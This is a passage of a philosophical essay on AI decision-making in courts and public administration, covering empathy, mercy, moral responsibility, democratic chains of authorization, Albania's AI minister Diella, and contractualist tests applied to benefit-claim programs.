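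Dana is present at her hearing, but anyone she might harm if she stays free is not. The bias can also work against her if the official finds it easier to feel for a victim who reminds him of his sister. Bloom instead proposes what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about people and reasoning about how to help them without trying to share their feelings.

In *Empathetic Judging and the Rule of Law* (2009), the legal scholar Susan Bandes defends empathy, by which she means the ability to understand another person's perspective. Empathy in this sense doesn't tell a judge who should win, but judges can't avoid using it. They empathize most easily with people whose lives resemble their own, often without noticing. A judge who resolves to do without empathy may therefore still empathize, but only with people like themselves.

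In 2009, for example, the US Supreme Court heard the case of Savana Redding, whose school had strip-searched her for painkillers when she was 13. One justice asked how this differed from changing for gym. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then the only woman on the court, said in an interview that her colleagues had never been a 13-year-old girl. The court later ruled that the search was illegal.

Bloom and Bandes disagree less than they seem to, because Bloom attacks shared feeling and Bandes defends understanding. If both are right, judges most need understanding, which seems to be the ability that depends least on feeling. A court could have a program describe how the search would have seemed to the girl, the nurse and the principal, and have it describe each person's perspective in every other case too. The program would have no experience of being a 13-year-old girl, but eight of the justices had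 none either. Because of its training data, the program may also describe some people's perspectives more accurately than others', so the court would need to test it for this.

### The repentant general

Spamann and Klöhn gave federal judges a war crimes appeal partly to test the effect of sympathy for the defendant, a general who had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether he was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The researchers wrote two versions of him. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Half the judges read a precedent that supported the conviction, and half read one that undermined it.

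For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The contrast with the judges was sharpest when the precedent supported the conviction:

| Defendant | Judges who upheld the conviction | GPT-4o runs that upheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 96% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 100% |

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model respond to sympathy. When they told it to do so because real judges do, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as no excuse. When they told it to reason like a legal realist, it upheld his conviction again and argued that the law was good. The defendant's character made a measurable difference only when they asked the model to assess the verdict as a legal scholar, and they report that it then agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

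Sympathy affected some newer models that read the whole file, but not consistently. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on Horvat at one of its two settings. *Judge AI* suggests that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it could take in only summaries of the longest documents. But the details of the defendant's character were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

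The judges' sympathy is hard to defend, even if it seems more humane than the machine's decisions. Remorse may be a reason to shorten a sentence, but this appeal was about guilt, and regret afterwards doesn't make a man less guilty. (*Judge AI* allows that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent.) The two defendants also differed in nationality, so the experiment can't show whether the judges responded to Horvat's repentance or were biased against Serbs. The experiment had only about eight judges for each combination, and the later experiment with 61 judges found no such effect.

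The model was instructed to act as an appeals judge, and appeals judges are supposed to ignore a defendant's charm when they decide a point of law, so its indifference doesn't show that it can't respond to a plea.

### Whether a machine can show mercy

Sympathy has a better claim to influence the punishment, where it may lead to mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, gives a reason for this but draws the weaker conclusion that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice. The argument seems to be:

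1. A humane legal system must be able to show mercy.
2. Mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules can't fully explain it.
3. A machine can do only what rules specify.
4. So a humane legal system needs human deciders.

Huq would object to the first step on the ground that nobody has a right to mercy. That may be true, but Dana could still complain about a system that made mercy impossible. Other critics think courts shouldn't show mercy at all. *Mercy in Context* quotes the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who calls mercy "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality", and lists Martha Nussbaum, Claudia Card and Duff among its defenders. Murphy argues that tempering justice means departing from it, which is a vice. In *Mercy*, Tasioulas (2003) replies that justice isn't the only value that matters in punishment, and that charity towards a wrongdoer can be a reason to give him less than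 he deserves.

In *The Compassionate Computer*, Dagan and Baron (2023) in effect reject the third step. They distinguish "justice mercy" from "pure mercy". Justice mercy can correct a punishment that would otherwise be disproportionate, for instance because prison would make a particular offender suffer unusually badly. Where this correction is a matter of calculation, a deductive algorithm could make it by applying rules that people wrote. Pure mercy departs from justice and is unpredictable. They think an algorithm could include it mainly by induction, or learning from examples.

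In Dana's case, a deductive program might reduce the 90 days by a fixed share because her child is in hospital. An inductive one might learn from thousands of old hearings which circumstances led officials to relent, including some that nobody had written down. It would also learn which people those officials pitied more easily, and so reproduce the bias that worries Bloom.

Even an unbiased program might be lenient without being merciful. Tasioulas thinks mercy has grounds that recur from case to case, such as a deprived upbringing or sincere repentance, and a program could presumably learn to recognise them. But he thinks leniency counts as mercy only if it comes from concern for the wrongdoer's plight. A government that releases prisoners to relieve overcrowding isn't showing them mercy. On this view, a program that doesn't care about Dana can't be merciful to her, though the legislators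 who told it to be lenient with parents of sick children could be.

In another paper, *Mercy*, Perry denies that mercy requires compassion. When Calais surrendered to Edward III, the king ordered the execution of six leading citizens, then spared them because his wife begged him to. He felt nothing for them and wanted to please her, but he still showed them mercy. Perry thinks mercy requires an intention to benefit the person, a change of mind by someone who was going to be harsh, and power that nobody else effectively constrains. The last condition is what it means to have someone "at your mercy".

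A sentencing judge doesn't have this kind of power. In 1999 a Texas judge gave Sharanda Jones life without parole for a cocaine conspiracy, although it was her first offence and involved no violence. In 2015 President Obama cut her sentence to the 16 years she had served. Perry argues that if the judge had chosen 16 years at the start, the sentence would have been just but not merciful, because a judge must weigh the factors that the law specifies, and an appeal court can correct a judge who doesn't. A president may consider or ignore whatever he likes. Perry concludes that lenient sentences aren't mercy, though pardons come close.

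If Perry is right, a program that replaced sentencing judges wouldn't remove any mercy from their courts. When people praise a merciful judge, they may mean one who fits the sentence to the person, which is a matter of justice. The argument from mercy would then support human control only over pardons, and even there a program could help. Obama said that the punishments of Jones and offenders like her didn't fit their crimes. A program could search every prisoner's file for similar cases, including the files of people who never asked for a pardon.

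Perry's account also shows that mercy has a drawback. To receive it, Dana has to depend on someone who can do as he likes with her, which was her complaint about her parole officer. Perry points out that the power to pardon fails Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think deciders who could be judged themselves are more willing to show mercy, but the person who needs mercy is still just as dependent on them.

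### Bearing the moral weight

*Should We Be Merciful to the Merciless* (Menashe 2021) distinguishes mercy as a separate consideration in sentencing from mercy as a state of mind in which a judge deliberates. An official in this state of mind would listen in the hope of finding a reason not to send Dana back to prison, but could still decide to send Dana back.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people are owed something similar when the stakes are high. Susienka starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. A decision with grave effects on someone's life shows this respect, Susienka thinks, only if somebody bears its moral weight. That person must endorse the decision for this particular individual and appreciate what it will mean for her. In Susienka's view, AI can't do this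 because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the shared vulnerability that can lead to compassion. An AI that sent Dana to prison would therefore fail to respect her dignity even if human experts agreed with its decision.

Susienka grants that some AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility. Even if they could, we would still have to ask whether people should hand over duties they owe one another. A judge, for example, already has duties to the defendant in front of her, as a doctor does to his patient.

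"Weight" could refer to a feeling or to a responsibility. Two officials might both send Dana back. One reads the whole file, asks about her son, explains the decision and is ready to defend it to anyone, then sleeps soundly. The other is just as careful but lies awake. Susienka thinks a decision like this shouldn't leave us unmoved, and we might well admire the second official more. But it is hard to say that the first wronged Dana. She was owed careful attention and someone who would stand behind the decision, but not the official's distress.

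If a program decides, the minister who adopted it could take responsibility for the system. But the minister has never heard of Dana, so nobody has considered her and concluded that she, in particular, should go to prison. This seems a real loss, and a more accurate program wouldn't repair it.

But courts have long accepted some dilution of this weight. Cobb County Courier's *AI is showing up in court cases* defends human juries on the grounds that struggling with doubt reminds jurors of their responsibility. It also cites legal historian James Whitman's suggestion that requiring unanimity gives jurors "moral comfort", because all twelve share the responsibility for a conviction. Susienka worries about responsibility so diffuse that nobody acknowledges it. A jury is far from that point, but a busy parole board may not be. If each official hears 40 cases a day, few of the people they judge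 get what Susienka thinks they are owed. In their case, Susienka's argument requires more officials and more time, as well as a human decider. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants public deliberation to settle which.

Susienka also worries about how people change when they no longer decide cases. Someone who has to apply a law to a person in front of her is likely to ask whether the law is a good one. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, develops a related argument from the philosopher Iris Murdoch's work on moral perception, meaning how we come to see people and situations more truly. An official who has sent dozens of parents to prison over missed appointments may come to see the rule as cruel, though it once looked fair. If a program applied the rule, nobody would have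 this experience. This is a reason for some people to deal closely with some cases, and perhaps for legislators to sit through a few hearings, but it doesn't show that Dana's own case needs a human decider.

### Kind words from a machine

Language models can now write convincingly sympathetic responses. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht ran four experiments in which 556 participants read accounts of personal experiences and compared responses from AI and from people. Participants rated the AI's responses as more compassionate, even when the human responses came from trained crisis workers, and even when participants knew which responses were which.

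*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written responses to their own emotional situations. The researchers varied only whether they attributed the responses to a human or to an AI. Participants found the responses more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human. Those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings.

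The two results are compatible because a response can be written well enough to outweigh the effect of the label, even if people value the same words less when they come from a machine. Rubin and colleagues also found that the effect came mainly from responses that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because an accurate description of your situation is useful whoever gives it, while "I feel for you" is a claim about the speaker, which is false if the speaker feels nothing.

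Participants in these studies wanted support, and the responder had no power over them. Dana might find a warm letter insulting if it came with a 90-day prison sentence, whoever wrote it. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* argues that human judges can speak to offenders and victims as one moral agent to another, and that AI judges may never be able to do this. It also admits that some human judges are better at it than others.

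A machine that performed well would no longer be open to the complaint that it misreads people or overlooks their hardships, but people could still complain that it feels nothing, even if it behaved perfectly. A model that learned from human writing would produce sympathetic sentences whether or not it felt anything, so its sentences are poor evidence of whether it does.

But Dana can't check what a human official feels either, and no appeal court would overturn a careful decision because the official was unmoved. If authority depended on feeling, people could rarely tell which decisions bound them, and human courts would fail Lazar's publicity requirement. A state can't guarantee that an official will feel anything for Dana, but it can require the official to meet her, hear about her son and know what 90 days in prison would do to them both. Most people who did that would feel something.

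## Democratic accountability and the chain of authorization

A state can require its officials to read files and meet people because it can discipline or dismiss those who don't. This control is also part of what makes their decisions democratic. Suppose an official, Ruth, stops Omar's disability benefit because she concludes he is fit to work. Omar never agreed to let her decide, and she may be no wiser than he is. Her right to decide comes from a chain of authorization in which voters elect a legislature, the legislature passes a benefits law and gives an agency the power to apply it, and the agency appoints Ruth.

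Each link passes authorization down towards Ruth and accountability back up towards the voters:

| Link | What goes down | What goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislature | The right to make law for everyone | Legislators defend their record and can lose their seats |
| Legislature and agency | The power to grant and stop benefits, within limits | The minister in charge answers questions and may have to resign |
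| Agency and official | The power to decide particular claims | Ruth explains her decisions, and her superiors can overrule or dismiss her |

Authorization explains why Ruth decides Omar's claim and his neighbour doesn't. Accountability gives her a reason to stay within the limits of her power. Legitimate authority needs both. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, holds the company to account by reviewing its decisions about what people may post and publishing reasoned opinions, as a court does. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that such procedures can legitimate how a platform moderates speech, but not its power to do so. Abiri is writing about acceptance, but the same is true of the right to decide.

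### When the last official is a machine

If a program replaces Ruth, the upper links in the chain stay the same. The lowest link partly survives too, since a tribunal can overrule the program and the agency can switch it off. The agency can't discipline a program, but it disciplines officials largely to make them more careful, and engineers can correct a program directly.

A more serious loss from replacing Ruth with a program is that she can refuse an unlawful order and the program can't. If a minister quietly tells 500 officials to reject claims that the law allows, one of them may well tell a journalist. With a program, as with Thomsen's sentencing program, the minister would only have to change a setting.

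Automation can also bring new people into the chain. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that it often requires outside experts, who make policy choices without authorization. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score, gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. If a contractor decides how much a doctor's letter counts in Omar's case, the contractor has made part of the country's benefits policy. The agency could repair this break in the middle of the chain without bringing Ruth back, by making that choice itself and publishing it.

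The authorization may also come from the wrong legislature. In the United Kingdom, Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the rules on data protection and medical devices that govern AI in those services. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that authority over a service must come from the level of government with the democratic mandate to run it.

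### The non-delegable core

For some decisions, repairs like these may not be enough. Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, argue that certain functions of government must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, even if AI could perform them well. Engin and colleagues include decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human must be present "in the act of deciding", and supervising from a distance or checking the results afterwards doesn't count. The argument is roughly this:

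1. Such a decision is legitimate only if someone is accountable for it and an unbroken chain of authorization connects it to the public.
2. To be accountable is to bear responsibility for the decision and be open to sanction, removal or overruling.
3. Authorization is "structurally a human relationship", so only humans can fill this role.
4. So a human must make the decision.

On this view, better technology wouldn't help and might make things worse, because the better a system performs, the harder it is to second-guess and the more people defer to it. Engin and Hand call this the accountability-capability paradox.

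Engin and colleagues argue that the people who write a program's rules don't thereby make its decisions, because rules written in advance don't settle the decisions in the core. They also don't think a second AI system could supply accountability by checking the first, since this adds a link to the chain without ending it in a person. They concede that a program may be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest, but say that this improves the decisions without making anyone responsible for them.

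The reply about rules covers only part of the core. If Omar loses his benefit because his savings exceed a published limit, the decision may be coercive and affect a fundamental right, but the rule settles it completely, so it's hard to see what Ruth's presence would add.

### Whether only humans can receive authority

Most of the argument depends on the claim that authorization is a relationship between humans, and Engin and colleagues do little to defend it. Suppose a country drafts soldiers by lottery. The draw is coercive and may lead to people's deaths, but nobody decides that Omar's son must go instead of his neighbour's. The draw is still authorized, because the legislature voted for it. Engin and colleagues say that a chain of authorization ending in an algorithm hasn't been traced to anyone, but Omar could trace it from the draw to the legislature and then to the voters, even if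 a machine made the draw.

They could reply that a lottery is only a tool, while an official has discretion. When Ruth takes the job, she accepts a duty to use her discretion for the purposes the law sets. If a program can't accept a duty, an agency that gives it discretion has created a power that the program has no obligation to use properly. This is a better argument, and it would apply to a language model that weighs medical evidence, unless an AI system could take on such a duty.

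But the agency can keep the duty even if the program can't have one. A farmer who leaves a dog to guard a yard gives it some discretion over whom to chase, and the farmer has to answer for it if the dog bites the postman. The postman can complain to the farmer even though the dog has no duties. But because the dog has none, the farmer shouldn't leave it loose if he can't control it.

Engin and colleagues' description of older governments also counts against requiring a human to make each decision. They say a minister bore personal responsibility for every decision made under the minister's authority. No minister was present when Ruth stopped Omar's benefit. If a minister can be accountable for Ruth's decisions without making them, a minister might also be accountable for a program's decisions.

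Engin and colleagues also accept that having a human decide each case doesn't solve every problem. A benefits system might slowly disadvantage one group through millions of decisions, each of which looks acceptable. Ruth wouldn't notice this from Omar's file. They want an institution that continuously monitors decisions for such patterns and has the power to correct them. A state would need this institution whether officials or programs made the decisions.

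### Someone who stands behind the decision

Tasioulas has a different reason for wanting a human at the end of the chain. A judge can commit herself to following the law and to a particular ruling as what the law requires. This allows her to take responsibility for the ruling and defend it to the litigants and the public, which he calls answerability. He thinks a machine can't do this, or take part in reciprocity, because it lacks rational autonomy.

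Tasioulas thinks answerability has value apart from its results, because people value it even when they strongly disagree with the ruling. Some litigants want their day in court although they expect to lose. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. (Dhami herself would choose the algorithm.)

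Volokh disagrees. He thinks a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable only as "means to an end", which is to get fair and sound results efficiently.

Disappointed litigants may value a responsible judge because responsible judges are usually right, just as a passenger can value a careful pilot even on a flight that goes badly, so their behaviour doesn't settle this. A better test is a case where nothing can change the result. Suppose a patient dies because a surgeon made a reasonable choice that turned out to be wrong. The surgeon could tell the family in person that the choice was hers and why she made it, or the hospital could send a letter with the same information. Most families would want to hear it from the surgeon. Volokh could say that surgeons take more care when they expect to face the family, which is probably true, but that doesn't explain why the family wants to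 see her.

Answerability seems to have some value of its own. Tasioulas leaves open how much accuracy would be worth giving up for answerability.

### Answering for a system

Legislators answer for a savings limit even though they do not know most of the people it affects. Similarly, the people who adopt a program, audit it and can withdraw it might answer for what it does. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that people can properly govern through algorithms if they have the authority to do so, follow legitimate procedures and aim at justified ends.

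Tasioulas agrees that humans remain responsible for automated systems, but thinks this responsibility differs from that of a human who decides a case. A minister who adopts a program answers to everyone it affects as a group, while a judge answers directly to the person whose case she decided. An agency could offer some of both by letting Omar take his objection to a named official, who would read his file and then either reverse the program's decision or defend it to him as her own. She would answer directly to him, provided she had the time and power to disagree with the program.

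The comparison with statutes is limited because a minister can't predict how a language model will assess every medical file, while a legislator can work out how a savings limit will affect any household. To answer for the model honestly, the minister would have to test it on many kinds of case and publish the results. The minister must also be able to stop using it. Engin and colleagues warn that systems built into public infrastructure can limit the choices of later governments. If the agency has dismissed Ruth and all her colleagues, a new government can't withdraw the model without leaving people unpaid, so the agency would need to keep enough trained staff to take over.

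The public must also have given the minister the right to adopt the program. Competence alone doesn't provide this right, so Stone and Mittelstadt examine three other possible sources and find problems with each.

Consent requires information and a reasonable alternative. People often don't know that a system is judging them or how it works, and Omar can't get his disability benefit anywhere else. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most likely to face systems they hadn't validly consented to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best make low-stakes uses legitimate.

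Public reason is the philosopher John Rawls's idea that political power must rest on principles that no reasonable citizen would reject. Citizens may agree in this way on basic rights, but designers also have to decide questions such as how many eligible people a program may wrongly refuse in order to catch one ineligible claimant. Reasonable people disagree about such questions, so designers often can't use public reason to settle them.

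Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorization, which gives citizens equal influence over a decision even when they can't agree on it. Rich and poor citizens don't have equal influence in any real democracy, but Stone and Mittelstadt think an imperfect process can still confer some legitimacy. Legislators also don't need to understand the technology. They already authorize insurance companies, set capital requirements and forbid discrimination without deciding anyone's premium.

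Insurance is an easier case than Omar's because a customer who dislikes one insurer can often try another. Where people can't leave, the legislature should settle more of the policy itself, including which mistakes are worse and what evidence counts. It could do that without having a human decide every claim.

### How responsibility gets lost

Such accountability failed badly in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The government gradually removed human review of the automated debt notices, and hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful. An official who read the fruit picker's file might have seen that she had earned nothing for half the year. According to Engin and colleagues, only a Royal Commission established who was accountable.

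But a similar disaster happened in the Netherlands even though officials remained in the process. For years, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often because of small paperwork mistakes, and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. It used a risk-scoring program to help choose which applications to check, and the program treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then examined those applications by hand, but the program's output didn't show why a family had been chosen.

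Everyone involved could shift responsibility to someone else. Officials could cite the program's score and their instructions. The tax authority could cite a strict law, and until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the harsh way the authority applied it. The government resigned in January 2021, but an election was already due two months later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he stayed in office.

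The Dutch chain of authorization had humans at every link, including the final decision. A rule requiring a human to decide each case would have changed little, because the officials who decided didn't know enough to question the score, and the people who could have stopped the policy didn't have to answer for it until years later.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania put an AI system much higher in the chain. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, reports that the state's information society agency built a chatbot called Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that Diella later received ministerial rank. Its task was to fight corruption in public procurement, where officials award government contracts.

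Procurement is an attractive place to try a program because a program has no use for a bribe, but the people who build it, choose its data and maintain it can still take bribes. A year after Diella's appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency behind Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Prime Minister Edi Rama still defends the project and, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), presented Diella at the United Nations later in September 2026 as a way to make the state more accountable.

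The allegations concern the agency and don't show that Diella made any corrupt decision. Diella's title is a separate problem. Ministers connect officials to the legislature, which can question ministers and force them out, and a human minister has something to lose by leaving office. The decree that set up the government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. If he answers for its decisions, Diella is a tool of his office and the title gives it no authority of its own. If he can avoid blame by pointing to the "minister", the title has made the state less accountable. Investigators can question the agency's staff, and a court can punish them if they rigged tenders, but neither could do the same to Diella.

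## Whether people could reasonably reject an AI decision-maker

A minister may have the right to replace Ruth with a program, and may answer for it in parliament, yet be unable to justify the change to a claimant who loses by it. An elected majority can authorize a system that serves most people well and ruins a few. Contractualism, a theory of right and wrong developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires more than majority approval. It holds that we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect, and that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that no one could reasonably reject.

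### How the test works

To apply Scanlon's test, we start with a principle, such as "the agency may let a program decide every disability claim". We then list the positions people would occupy under this principle and its alternatives, including the claimant whom the program wrongly refuses, the claimant who gets her money sooner, and the taxpayer. For each position, we look for the strongest objection someone in it would have. The principle fails if one person's objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to an alternative.

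We compare these objections one against another and never add them up. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's story of Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so the rescuers should free him however many people are watching. For the same reason, if a program saves each of 20 million taxpayers $3 a year, that can't justify taking away one disabled person's income.

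People can object to a rule for reasons other than welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, a rule that assigns burdens by race may leave its victims no worse off than a lottery would, but they can object that it fails to respect them. So the test allows complaints about how a decision was made, including the complaint that no human made it.

### Why wanting a human is not enough

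Such a complaint must rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which anyone in that position would have. Imagine that a city has to remove hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors. One resident, who can't resist investigating warnings, climbs over the barrier and damages her lungs. She would have been better off if the city had told nobody. But she can't reasonably reject the policy of warning people, because objections must appeal to "commonly available information about what people have reason to want", and people generally have reason to want control over the risks they face.

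The objection "I want a human to decide" fails in the same way if it only expresses a taste, even one that most survey respondents share. But if the claimant wants someone to take responsibility for deciding against her, or doesn't want a decision that marks her as an inferior, she has a generic reason that greater accuracy wouldn't address. These objections count under the test, but the test doesn't determine how strong they are.

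Some people's objections rest on more than taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of risk includes Jeb, an Amish farmer who has thought about modern technology and rejects it. If Jeb became disabled, he might object to a machine deciding his disability claim, and it would be disrespectful to treat this as a whim. Few claimants share his convictions, but everyone has reason to want room to live by their own. That is a good argument for letting Jeb choose a human panel, but it doesn't give him grounds to object to the program deciding other people's claims.

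### A panel and a program

Suppose that 1,000 people who qualify for disability benefit apply each year. A human panel takes nine months to decide each claim and wrongly refuses 100 of them. Its mistakes depend on which members hear the case, so anyone who applies again has the same 90% chance of success. A program would decide each claim within a day and wrongly refuse 20. But it always gives the same file the same answer, so those 20 people get nothing until the agency replaces the program five years later. For simplicity, we measure burdens in months without the benefit and assume that nobody gets back pay.

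Ines is one of the 20, and she goes without for 60 months. Paul is the unluckiest claimant under the panel, which refuses him three times before approving him after 36 months. About one person in a group of 1,000 will be this unlucky. Either system would readily approve Grace, but the panel makes her wait nine months.

Before applying, no claimant knows which position they will end up in. A claimant can expect to spend 10 months without the benefit under the panel (9 ÷ 0.9) and 1.2 months under the program (0.02 × 60). Everyone has reason to prefer the program, so nobody could reasonably reject it in favour of the panel.

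Afterwards, the test supports the panel instead. Ines's 60 months are a heavier burden than Paul's 36 or Grace's nine, so she can reject the program. The claimants' burdens total 10,000 months under the panel and 1,200 under the program, but this doesn't change the result because the test doesn't add burdens up.

Grace's case could reverse the result again. If she loses her home while she waits and her health never recovers, she may have a stronger objection than Ines does. She is easy to overlook because the panel decided her case correctly, so counts of its errors don't include her.

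### Judging before or after

In 1998 Scanlon favoured judging principles by how people's lives actually turn out. This seems to forbid almost everything useful. For example, a careful driver kills Bob, a pedestrian. Bob would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, and his objection to allowing driving is stronger than anyone's objection to the inconvenience of life without cars.

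Scanlon has since changed his position, and credits the philosopher Johann Frick. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) examines Frick's argument. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Someone who cared only about Ann, one of the children, would choose the second vaccine for her, and the same is true of every other child. If we choose it for all of them, about 1,000 will die, but we can tell each child that we did what was best for her given what we knew at the time. The agency could give Ines the same justification.

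Rüger isn't persuaded. He imagines a villain who has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25, who will survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured. You should save Zeta. If the glass were painted so that nobody knew who was in the weak box, each hostage would have a better prospect if the villain shot at that box. Rüger can't see why painting the glass should make it right to let someone die.

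The agency could make its program easier to justify by taking care not to learn whom it harms. Suppose all 20 of the program's mistakes fall on the 40 claimants who have a rare nerve condition. If the agency discovers this in advance, a claimant with the condition can expect 30 months without the benefit (0.5 × 60), compared with 10 under the panel, and she can reject the program before it decides any cases. If the agency never checks, her expected burden is 1.2 months, the same as everyone else's, and she has no objection. Holm and Loi, in *Algorithmic Decision Making and Morally Permissible Risk Imposition*, treat the fairness of algorithms as a question of whether someone could reasonably reject the risk of being misclassified, and they note that this risk may depend on the person's group. An agency that relies on the average burden has to look for such groups first.

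Steuwer's solution is to distinguish outcomes that are already settled but unknown from outcomes that are not yet settled. If a dust cloud over California will kill the one resident with a certain gene, her fate is fixed although nobody can name her, and Steuwer gives her the full complaint of someone facing certain death. If a roulette wheel will pick the victim by pure chance, each of the 40 million residents has only a tiny complaint. Ines resembles the resident with the gene, since her file and the program's design settle her refusal before she applies. Paul resembles someone under the wheel, if the panel members are chosen by real chance. (Rüger doubts that chance of this kind exists.) On Steuwer's view, then, Ines can object to 60 months from the start, while each of the panel's claimants can object only to an expected 10, so the program fails even though it makes a fifth as many mistakes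 as the panel.

But Ines's objection is strong mainly because she can't take her claim to anyone else. If the program decided first and people it refused could take their claims to the panel, Ines could expect to wait 10 months, as she would have under the panel alone.

| Principle | Average months without benefit | Longest likely wait among 1,000 claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The panel decides every claim | 10 | 36 months |
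| The program decides every claim | 1.2 | 60 months |
| The program decides, with appeal to the panel | 0.2 | 18 months |

The third principle does best whether we judge before or after. People who don't qualify will appeal too, as Huq warned, but the panel would still hear fewer cases than when it heard everyone. The figures depend on people appealing when they should, and on the panel judging each claim afresh instead of deferring to the program.

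Allowing an appeal also fits a distinction that many people draw. The philosopher Frances Kamm asks whether a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. She also asks whether the city may forbid an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian when the delay would kill the five patients on board. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second. Similarly, the agency might be able to justify launching a program that will make some mistakes, but not leaving the mistake in Ines's case uncorrected once she has pointed it out.

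### What people could reasonably endorse

Houston's school district used software scores as its sole ground for removing some teachers. It refused to correct clerical errors because it would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which would change other teachers' scores. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) discuss this case in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* and propose that an action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse, either because they suit her own values or because they are fair terms of cooperation. Unlike Scanlon's test, theirs allows a person to assess a principle as fair or unfair even if it doesn't affect her interests.

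Their main example is IMPACT, which Washington, DC used to score its teachers. The city fired roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from an estimate of how far she had raised her pupils' test results. Rubel and colleagues ask whether teachers could endorse such a system, and look at four things:

- Reliability: IMPACT couldn't dependably separate bad teaching from the effects of poverty on pupils.
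- Responsibility: a teacher may score badly because she ignored the curriculum or because her classroom has no air conditioning, and only the first is her doing.
- Stakes: teachers might accept even a crude score as private feedback, but not as grounds for dismissal.
- Relative burden: the system probably fell hardest on teachers in the poorest districts, where minority teachers tend to work.

None of these conditions requires a human decision-maker. A program could meet them, and a head teacher who fired people based on gossip would not. The disability program is reliable overall, but the stakes are high and all its mistakes affect people with the same medical condition, so those people couldn't endorse it unless they could appeal.

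Hill, in *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, objects that the test is false and unnecessary. To show it is false, he imagines an AI that looks after the last survivors of a nuclear war and will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. One survivor could still permissibly hug another, yet the survivors couldn't all endorse a principle that allows it. Rubel and colleagues could answer that the threat gives people a reason not to agree, which isn't a reason to think hugging is unfair.

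Hill's other objection is stronger. The four conditions explain what was wrong with IMPACT, but someone who cares only about consequences, or only about virtue, could accept them all. Hill therefore suggests condemning an algorithm when every plausible moral theory and common sense agree that its use is wrong. This works for IMPACT, which was bad by all of these standards, but it doesn't settle whether to use an accurate program that fails a few people badly. Someone who adds up consequences would choose the program over the panel, since 1,200 months are fewer than 10,000, and Ines would disagree. A test of what can be justified to her is most useful in cases like this, where the theories disagree.

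### One rule everywhere

Being refused by the same machine every time is a bigger problem for Ines than being refused by a machine. Creel and Hellman (2022) centre their argument on this repetition in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They think a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces doesn't wrong the rest, because employers generally have no duty to choose well. (Benefits are different because the law sets who qualifies, so refusing Ines even once when she qualifies wrongs her.) Different managers have different quirks, so an applicant rejected by one could try another. If a single algorithm replaces them all, its quirk can shut someone out of a whole line of work, as may have happened to Kyle Behm.

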